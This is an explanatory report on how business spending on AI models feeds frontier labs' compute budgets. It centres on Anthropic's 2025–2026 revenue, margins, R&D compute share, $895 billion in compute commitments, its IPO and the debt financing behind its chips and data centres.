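# Enterprise AI revenue, frontier compute budgets and the race between labs

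## How a company's AI spending reaches a training budget

Frontier labs train AI models that are among the most capable available. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, earn money mainly by selling access to their models. Google, Meta and SpaceX run frontier labs inside much larger businesses. All of them need compute, the computing power of AI chips, to run finished models for customers and to develop new ones.

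Much of the labs' income is enterprise revenue, which is what businesses and public bodies pay for a lab's models, either directly or through a cloud provider (a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google that rents out data-centre capacity). It excludes consumer subscriptions and advertising. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs and finances of AI, put the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at a yearly pace of $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure also grew, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

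Customers' money pays for part of the compute that labs use to train their next models. A firm that buys AI to process its invoices may therefore help fund a race in which labs spend more, or release models sooner and with less caution, to keep rivals from getting ahead. How much it contributes depends on what happens to its payment before any of it reaches a training budget.

### What a business pays for

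Labs sell to businesses by the token, by the seat, or through a cloud provider. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, roughly three to four characters of text. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) explains that providers quote one price per million tokens for input (the prompt and its context) and a higher one for output (the generated text). Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* (November 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells for long and demanding projects, costs $10 and $50.

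An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. If an engineer asks one to fix a bug, and it reads two million tokens of code and writes 100,000, the job costs $10 on Opus 5.5, before Anthropic's discounts for repeated input. Ten such jobs a day over twenty working days come to $2,000 a month. A standard seat on Anthropic's Team plan costs $20 to $25 per user per month and includes a usage allowance. Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan starts at $20 per seat per month, with a minimum of 20 seats, and bills usage on top at token rates, so a customer that relies on agents pays mostly for usage.

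This is why consumption brought Anthropic $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, against $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Sacra took these figures from the company's S-1, the registration statement a US company files before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) equates consumption revenue with revenue from enterprise customers. This is only roughly accurate, since businesses also buy subscription seats and some individuals buy tokens.

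A business can also buy Claude on the platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its existing purchasing arrangements with them. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that much of its revenue lacks long-term commitments and that customers can often reduce their usage or terminate with little or no notice. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet booked, less than the revenue it had booked in the previous three months.

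### What the lab books as revenue

Labs and journalists quote two kinds of revenue figure, and confusing them leads to large errors. Recognised revenue, the figure in a company's filings, is the sales it booked in a past period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, so it measures the current pace of sales rather than money received.

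Run-rate and recognised revenue differ widely when a company grows quickly. Anthropic's run-rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion over 2025, according to You and Bye, but it recognised only $4.585 billion for the year. That total is in the expected range, since revenue would come to $5 billion if the run-rate had risen in a straight line and about $3.6 billion if it had grown at a constant percentage rate. Comparing the $9 billion with Anthropic's 2025 compute bill would therefore overstate customers' contribution by roughly a factor of two. Later figures also show a gap. Sacra estimated a run-rate of $80 billion at the end of October 2026, while the $16.956 billion that Anthropic recognised in the third quarter comes to about $68 billion a year when multiplied by four.

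When a lab sells through a cloud provider, its reported revenue also depends on whether it books sales gross or net. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a lab's model on a cloud platform and the provider keeps $20. A lab that books gross records $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while a lab that books net records $80 of revenue. Both have $80 left, so the choice does not change what the lab can spend on training, but it makes the first lab's revenue look a quarter larger. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), Anthropic's booking practice inflates its headline revenue relative to labs that report net.

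The share of the $100 that the lab receives matters more for training. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI historically received only 20% of the revenue from its models that Microsoft hosted and sold, and has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026. A company that buys an OpenAI model from Microsoft today therefore adds nothing directly to OpenAI's revenue.

### What is left for research

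Each request from a customer uses inference compute, the compute that runs finished models. The share of revenue that remains after the cost of serving customers is the gross margin. At a margin of 40%, a dollar of sales costs the lab 60 cents to serve and leaves 40 cents, out of which it must pay its staff, its offices and its sales force. The rest can go to R&D compute, which covers experiments, data generation and training. A lab that wants to spend more on R&D compute than remains has to bring in new capital, either from investors who buy shares or from lenders. It may also raise more than it needs and bank the difference. Put together:

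> R&D compute = revenue − inference compute − staff and other costs + new capital − cash saved

This is an identity because every dollar that comes into a lab is either spent or saved. It holds for any lab in any year, so it cannot predict what a lab will do when revenue falls, but it does limit the choices. A lab that loses a dollar of sales must spend less on serving customers, spend less on staff and other things, raise more capital, draw on its savings, or spend less on R&D compute.

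The identity fits labs that rent their chips, because rented compute is a running cost. Epoch AI found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, was $482 million in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. However, the company has begun to buy some of its own equipment. A developer like Google, which builds its own data centres, spends the money years before it can use the compute, so the identity needs a separate term for capital expenditure.

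Anthropic in 2025 makes a good historical baseline, because the company had substantial sales that year and did not come close to covering its costs. Epoch AI based its estimate on reporting by the news outlet The Information. As of December 2025, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies total costs of $9.7 billion. The Information also reported $4.1 billion of spending on training models, which Epoch took to be the whole of R&D compute, and a gross margin of 40%, which implies $2.7 billion of inference compute. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch calls the estimate somewhat speculative. In the terms of the identity, in billions of dollars:

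> 4.1 = 4.5 − 2.7 − 2.9 + 5.2

The last number is new capital minus cash saved, the amount that investors had to cover.

Whether customers paid for any of the research depends on which costs are counted first. After inference, revenue left $1.8 billion, enough to cover 44% of the R&D compute. But staff and other costs came to more than that. If revenue goes to them first, investors paid for all of the R&D compute, plus $1.1 billion of the staff and other costs. Money is interchangeable, so neither answer is the correct one. Either way, investors filled a gap larger than the entire R&D compute bill.

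Secondhand figures from Anthropic's own accounts now allow a check on the estimate. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) relayed Reuters' reporting on a draft of the prospectus in September 2026.

| Anthropic in 2025, $ billion | Epoch AI's estimate | Draft prospectus, via Dina |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.5 | nearly 4.6 |
| Inference and R&D compute | 6.8 | 7.33 (with other infrastructure) |
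| Staff and other costs | 2.9 | 5.32 (by subtraction) |
| Total costs | 9.7 | 12.65 |
| Shortfall | 5.2 | 8.06 |

Epoch's estimates were close on revenue and compute but $2.4 billion too low on staff and other costs. Pay in shares probably accounts for much of the difference. Epoch intended its totals to include such pay, but it worked backwards from a loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and Anthropic excludes share-based pay from the adjusted profit figures it publishes. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, so the larger loss does not mean Anthropic needed $8 billion from investors to keep running. According to Sacra, Anthropic's operations used only about $2 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025.

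Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors in a September 2025 funding round and ended the year with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, has since counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. A lab with reserves that large can keep paying for its R&D compute for some time after its customers cut their spending.

The 2025 proportions no longer hold. That year Anthropic took in about 63 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure; by the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08, according to Tully. Its filing for the first half of 2026 reported $2.4 billion in costs for serving customers on $16.28 billion of revenue, which is the 85% margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The 40% and 85% figures may not count exactly the same costs,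 but the change is too large for different definitions to explain all of it.

### Where the R&D compute goes

A lab's training budget pays for the final run that produces the next model and, before that, for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models the lab never releases. The final run accounts for a minority of R&D compute.

Epoch AI's first evidence came from OpenAI in 2024. It estimated the company's total R&D compute spending from press descriptions of investor documents. These gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch guessed two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion and total R&D compute at $5 billion. A three-year period would make the total $6 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures include a projection for the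 last quarter.

To estimate the cost of final runs, Epoch looked at the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Those ranges imply a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion, so even at the high end, the run would have taken less than a quarter of the $5 billion. Epoch's central estimate for all the final runs together is about $500 million, or 9.6%.

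One company in one year is thin evidence. In January 2026 two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose their R&D compute, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for them. They matched each company's spending over twelve months to the models it released over a twelve-month window that began a quarter later, to allow for the delay between training a model and releasing it. They then converted each model's training compute into dollars. The amount of training is a count of floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs:

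> cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips, which peak at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, takes about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation and costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Neither utilisation nor price is public, so Denain and Wu drew values for both at random from plausible ranges, repeated this 50,000 times and reported the spread of the results.

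Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the share to about 12%, but that is too low because their research costs remain in the total. Z.ai's disclosed total covers only fees to outside compute suppliers, so its true share is smaller if the company did much research on its own hardware. These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

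Denain and Wu also tested whether followers spend differently from leaders. A company behind the frontier can learn what works from others' publications and products, skip many of the experiments, and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai does not, but with only three companies and wide error bars, the question remains open. If followers do save compute this way, the money a leading lab spends on exploration would also help the rivals who copy its results. MiniMax and Z.ai depended on outside capital even more than Anthropic did. According to Epoch's figures, MiniMax's costs were nearly six times its revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai's were more than eleven times its revenue in the first half.

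Because exploration takes most of the money, the size of a lab's newest model is a poor guide to its budget. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. A lab short of money could instead cancel experiments and keep the final run for its next model, and outsiders would see no change until the generation after that.

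### The compute feedback loop

You and Bye describe a "compute feedback loop", in which "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI". Both revenue and the investment it attracts feed the loop. If every link is strong, each enterprise purchase helps pay for a model that will bring in more purchases.

There is good recent evidence that better models raise revenue. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and Anthropic's revenue run-rate then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. They also point out that such a burst of growth can fade. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT appeared, to a pace of $1 billion a year in 2023, and then threefold in 2024. Revenue can also rise without better models as more companies adopt existing ones, and You and Bye expect that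 sales would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow.

A lab's compute spending can run ahead of its revenue. Labs sign compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease capacity for years ahead, long before customers have promised the money. Anthropic's commitments came to about $895 billion in its filing of 2 November 2026, and much of that is payable whether or not the company uses the capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest labs are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits. Investors and lenders therefore have to cover the difference, based on the sales they expect. The last link, from compute to better models, is the hardest to measure from outside because much of the spending goes to experiments that labs never publish.

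Business customers directly affect only one of these links, the one from better models to revenue, by choosing whether to buy. The lab, its investors and its lenders decide how much compute the lab then gets. On 2025 figures, each dollar of cancelled spending left Anthropic with 40 cents less for staff, research and savings, provided it could also cut the 60 cents it spent on inference compute. At early 2026 margins, the loss would be about 85 cents. Whether the loss reduces the research budget depends on how much of it other customers, savings and new investment cover, and on whether investors see one buyer's departure as a sign that others will follow.

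## Anthropic: business customers and a compute bill growing fourfold a year

Investors covered Anthropic's losses in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, its customers paid $33.2 billion, its compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion, and its operations generated $6.6 billion in net cash, according to Sacra's summary of the S-1. Anthropic is therefore the clearest case of enterprise revenue paying for frontier compute. The company first published the S-1 on 26 October 2026 and added unaudited third-quarter results on 2 November. The figures below come from outlets that quote one version or the other.

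### Revenue against compute

Published totals are enough to work out each quarter's compute bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the first-half total, and Sacra gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated that the third-quarter bill was 77.4% higher than the second, which implies about $5.56 billion for the second quarter and about $3.39 billion for the first. Revenue and operating results come from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. "Other costs" in the table is the remainder, mainly staff, sales and pay in shares.

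| Anthropic in 2026, $ billion (rounded) | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.86 |
| Other costs | 3.01 | 5.02 | 7.66 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

Anthropic calls the ratio in the last row "compute efficiency". It was only 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tully. It rose because revenue grew much faster than compute spending. Third-quarter revenue was about twelve times as high as a year earlier, while compute spending was a little under five times as high.

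Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year since 2023, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI still spends more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, as Epoch AI noted. Anthropic will spend about $29 billion in 2026 if its fourth quarter matches its third. If both growth rates held, Anthropic would catch up in about two years, but that is a long time to project such rapid growth, and the two companies may not count the same costs as compute.

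### Who pays

Businesses bring in roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue, by two measures. Usage-based billing, most of which comes from businesses, made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months brought in 74% of revenue in that period, or $26.1 billion, and few individuals spend that much. That leaves out businesses that spent less, so the true share is probably higher than 74%.

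On 30 September 2026 Anthropic had more than 11,900 of these large customers, up from 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them had spent over $1 million and about 250 had spent over $10 million, according to Rijo. Large customers spent about $2.2 million on average, while some 40 million smaller customers averaged about $230.

Anthropic still gets a large share of its revenue from a few customers. Dina, citing Reuters, reported that two customers provided nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer reached 10%, but the top five together provided about 25%. In the third quarter, the top five provided 21%.

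Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure normally compares what a company's customers from a year ago pay now with what they paid then, including those who left or cut back and excluding new ones. At 900%, a group that paid $1 million a year ago pays $9 million now. Total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period, so if the measure covers all customers, nearly three-quarters of current revenue comes from customers Anthropic already had a year ago. Most of the growth therefore came from existing customers using far more tokens. Those customers could also cut their spending sharply without leaving.

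Coding tools seem to account for much of this usage, but their share has to be inferred because Sacra breaks down revenue by billing method, not product. Claude Code, an agent that edits and tests software, went on sale in February 2025, and the steepest growth came after coding agents became much more useful late that year. In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) argues that the main threat to further growth is that demand for Claude Code and similar products may saturate.

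More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models released in the past six months, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). This could mean that Anthropic would lose its sales quickly if it stopped training, or only that customers switch to the latest Claude model whenever one appears and would have kept paying for the previous one. The figure alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but a lab that believes the first has a strong reason to protect its research budget even when sales are weak.

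Most of Anthropic's business customers can easily switch to another provider. Many already use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. Sacra cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which makes contract review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Cursor, a coding platform, built its own Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Businesses that buy Claude through Google Cloud can also find Google's competing Gemini models there.

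Anthropic has tried to keep customers by offering cheaper tokens to those who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, according to Kahn. Its revenue under contract but not yet booked rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. Anthropic may also have to turn some customers away. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue, about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms.

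### How a profit became a loss

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. In the third it lost $567 million, although revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Compute costs rose by $4.3 billion and other costs by $2.6 billion. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations.

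Anthropic normally reserves capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). When demand exceeded those reservations, the company rented more at short notice, probably in large part from SpaceX. Anthropic said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about 32 cents of extra compute spending in the second quarter and about 80 cents in the third.

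Deutscher describes the $5.0 billion as a charge, but only part of it is an extra cost, because Anthropic would have had to pay something for that capacity under any contract. The extra cost is the premium over the long-term price, which Anthropic has not disclosed. Anthropic would have broken even for the quarter if the same compute had cost 11% less, and it would have matched the second quarter's ratio of revenue to compute spending if the price had been about a third lower.

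Without the donation charge, which used no cash, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. Adjusted operating margin, which leaves out donations and pay in shares, is the more useful measure. It fell from 19% to 15%, which the company attributed mainly to short-term compute. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that adjusted profit still rose slightly in dollars.

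Revenue growth also slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. According to Nolan, price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practice relative to rivals' models. He cites customers' dislike of several Opus releases and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and notes claims that usage dips seasonally in the third quarter. Williams leaves open whether growth will resume or demand is close to saturated.

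Anthropic's third quarter also shows that customer demand can raise a lab's compute spending within months, even at a poor price. Most of its compute spending cannot fall that quickly because it is committed under long contracts.

### What the $895 billion consists of

Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion by the amended filing of 2 November 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Earlier reports gave much smaller totals, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because outlets counted different things. Dina relayed the September draft's figure of $518 billion with six partners. In October, Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. The November total also includes short-term commitments, leases that have not started and contracts signed after 30 September.

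The largest pieces, listed below, come from different versions of the filing and may overlap, so they do not add up to the total.

| Supplier or type of contract | Amount, $ billion | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, leases of Google-designed chips | about 161 | September draft |
| Anthropic Direct, data-centre leases | 125 | October |
| Google, cloud capacity | at least 121 | November |
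| SpaceX, Nvidia chips through 2029 | up to 120.5 | October |
| Amazon, cloud capacity | 110 | September draft |
| Oracle | more than 100 | November |
| Microsoft, cloud capacity | 31 | September draft |

Anthropic Direct is the company's programme for equipping its own data centres. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic pays them rent over five years, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors adds that Anthropic can secure the data-centre space early and put off ordering the chips until it knows how many it needs. Anthropic plans to use this capacity to replace the expensive short-term compute. Direct would also make Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it compute, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it.

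About $681.6 billion of the total, or 76%, is firm. The other $213.8 billion depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or premises, or falls under contracts with termination rights. The proportions were similar in earlier versions of the filing. Tully put the non-cancellable part at 70% of the contracts he counted, and Dina reported that about 80% of the draft total was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of how much Anthropic used. For example, Anthropic must pay the shortfall if it uses less of Google's cloud than it promised.

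Anthropic expects to pay $447.5 billion before 2031 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The first part averages about $105 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. If compute spending stayed at the same share of revenue as in the last two quarters, Anthropic would need sales of about $180 billion to $220 billion a year to cover that much compute, roughly three times the current pace. Williams similarly concludes that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars.

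The near-term compute payments are the firmest. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and only about $4.3 billion of that is conditional or can be terminated. Its contracted revenue of $13.8 billion would cover a fifth of the bill, even if all of it arrived within the year. The rest would have to come from pay-as-you-go customers or Anthropic's cash. If many of those pay-as-you-go customers left in early 2027, Anthropic would still owe most of the compute payments, but it could use the spare chips for research.

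Anthropic warned that some of its providers rely on outside financing or credit support to buy chips and build capacity, and that contracted capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, which rents out AI chips, ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its building.

### From revenue to valuation to cash

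Fast-growing sales let Anthropic raise larger sums while selling smaller stakes. The share of the company that new investors received in each round is roughly the money raised divided by the company's value after the round.

| Fundraising | Raised, $ billion | Company value, $ billion | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Series F | 13 | 183 | 7.1% |
| February 2026, Series G | 30 | 380 | 7.9% |
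| May 2026, Series H | 65 | 965 | 6.7% |
| November 2026, stock-market flotation | about 79 | about 1,500 | about 5% |

GIC (2026), a Singaporean institutional investor, was among those that led the 2026 private rounds, and said its money would fund frontier research, product development and more infrastructure. Anthropic said that the $65 billion May round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon.

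Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (17 November 2026) proposed an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company listed on 19 November with a base offering of 980 million shares at $83, worth about $81 billion. The shares closed their first day 17% higher, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Under the 17 November terms, existing shareholders were selling about 3% of the shares. If that proportion held, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees.

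The IPO gave public investors little control over how the company spends this money. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, so other shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the board.

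Anthropic's cash and short-term investments rose from $20.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $131.9 billion on 30 September 2026. The increase of about $112 billion is larger than the $95 billion it raised in its two private rounds of 2026, so the company did not draw on its investors' money over those nine months. It also had $14.8 billion of available credit. The flotation proceeds would bring its cash to about $211 billion, enough for three years of payments at the rate due over the next twelve months.

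Investors' money still helped Anthropic grow, since a supplier is more likely to build a data centre for a customer with $100 billion in the bank. The money also protects the research budget if sales fall. Investors' reaction to the third-quarter slowdown suggests they will tolerate some disappointment. Mowshowitz noted that prediction markets on Anthropic's value fell by only about 4% on the reported results, though he thought traders already expected a weak quarter. A few weeks later Anthropic sold shares at a price above the proposed range.

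### Why the net loss is mostly an accounting charge

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its revenue, but its operating loss was only $1.3 billion. Changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar financing accounted for $94.3 billion of the difference, and other non-operating items for the remaining $8.5 billion or so.

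A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion with the right to swap the loan for shares at today's price. If the share price triples, those shares are worth $3 billion. A company that carries the note at fair value, its current estimated worth, then records the $2 billion increase as an expense, even though it has paid no cash. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion to $965 billion in under nine months, which made its notes much more valuable, so its reported loss rose sharply. The same kind of charge made up about $34 billion of its $42 billion net loss in 2025.

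These values are estimates and can differ widely. Cape Fear Advisors found in *Adding it Up* (2026) that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. The exact value hardly matters for the compute budget, because the charge takes no cash from Anthropic and the company settles the notes mainly by issuing shares. Existing shareholders bear the cost by ending up with a smaller part of the company.

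### The missing split between training and serving

Anthropic reports a single figure for compute and infrastructure and does not divide it between inference and R&D. Revenue per dollar of compute doesn't show the split either, because the compute spending in that ratio covers both.

Outside estimates conflict, so the 85% gross margin for the first half of 2026 is uncertain. It relies on a serving cost of $2.4 billion, which Kahn reports alongside $9.7 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for research. These total $12.1 billion, but Anthropic reported $8.9 billion for all compute and infrastructure, so at least one of Kahn's two figures must include other costs or be wrong.

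If all third-quarter compute spending had gone to serving customers, Anthropic's margin after the compute cost of serving them would have been 42% of revenue. Some of that spending certainly went to research, so the actual margin was higher. It must also have improved since 2025, when Epoch AI worked from a reported 40%. At 40%, serving customers in the first nine months of 2026 would have cost $19.9 billion, more than Anthropic's whole compute bill for the period.

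Older or disputed proportions suggest that Anthropic spent roughly $5.9 billion to $7.2 billion of its $9.9 billion third-quarter compute bill on R&D. The lower figure uses Epoch AI's estimate that R&D took about 60% of compute spending in 2025. The higher figure uses the share for the first half, which was about 73% if the $2.4 billion serving cost is right. The lower figure may be closer, because Anthropic rented its short-term compute to meet high demand. Either figure is more than the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimated Anthropic spent on R&D compute in all of 2025.

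## Loans for Anthropic's chips and data centres, raised before the revenue came

Much of the capacity Anthropic has committed to lease does not exist yet, so somebody has to pay for the chips and buildings before the company can use them. In November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since traced nearly that much debt to the plan, $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for data centres. Companies set up for the purpose, not Anthropic itself, borrowed the money, and they will repay it from rent that Anthropic and its data-centre landlord, Fluidstack, have promised to pay.

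Insurers, banks and credit funds want predictable repayments. A long lease fixes the size and timing of Anthropic's payments, but lenders still have to judge whether the company will make them, and it has grown so fast that it has little record of stable cash flow. Epoch calls the solution vendor-supported financing. A supplier that profits from the project provides a backstop, a promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if the lab or its landlord stops paying. The supplier puts up no cash at the start, and lenders charge less because they can rely on an older company with several sources of income.

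### The chip loan

Anthropic agreed to lease more than one gigawatt of TPUs for five years. TPUs are AI chips that Google develops with the chipmaker Broadcom, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A special purpose vehicle, a company created for this one transaction, borrows from investors, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loan, and lenders have a claim on the racks if Anthropic stops paying.

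Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks. Lenders release the money as the racks arrive, in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, so the debt stays roughly in line with the value of the equipment they could seize. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The debt has three layers, called tranches.

| Tranche | Amount, $ billion | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Order of repayment |
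|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | US Treasury yield plus 1 point | yes | first |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | yes | first |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | no | after A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Suppose the vehicle then still owed $17 billion to the A lenders and $3 billion to the B lenders. If the racks sold for $12 billion, the A lenders would take all of it, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $5 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $18 billion, the A lenders would be repaid in full, Broadcom would owe nothing, and the B lenders would get $1 billion. Broadcom capped its exposure at $29 billion.

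In June 2026, 张 reported in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that the vehicle will repay the notes in full within five years. At an average interest rate of about 6%, equal instalments would come to roughly $8 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of 2025.

### What Broadcom's promise is worth

The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 notes. A2 lenders have two protections that B lenders lack, Broadcom's backstop and the right to be repaid first, so the backstop explains only part of the gap. Epoch therefore treats the gap as an upper bound on the backstop's value. On $24 billion of fully drawn A2 notes, that is at most $660 million a year in interest.

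Quartz (2026) reported that the B notes sold at face value, while 张 reported a price of 98 to 99 cents on the dollar. The lower price would put their yield slightly above 8.5% and make the gap slightly wider.

The upper bound also applies only to the amounts that investors bought. They lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, but this does not show that they would have lent another $30 billion at a similar rate. Many insurers and pension funds buy mainly highly rated debt, and Broadcom's credit let the vehicle sell to them. Athene, Apollo's own insurance company, was among the buyers of the A2 notes. Some bidders had not seen Anthropic's accounts, according to a *Financial Times* report that 张 cites, so they had good reason to rely on Broadcom's. The backstop may mainly have let the vehicle borrow more, an effect that the interest rates cannot measure.

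### The data-centre loans

The chips need buildings with large power connections. Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, counting only the power available to the computing equipment. The last column shows each project's debt divided by its capacity.

| Project | Developer | Capacity, megawatts | Debt, $ billion | Debt per megawatt, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
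| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.25 | 13.3 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | 5.7 | 13.3 |

The last two projects borrowed far more per megawatt than the others. Their buildings may cost more, or their developers may have put in less of their own money.

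At each site, a project company borrows the money, then builds and owns the data centre. Fluidstack rents the finished capacity and supplies it to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Working with several developers lets Anthropic build in parallel on sites that already have power connections and permits, which are scarce.

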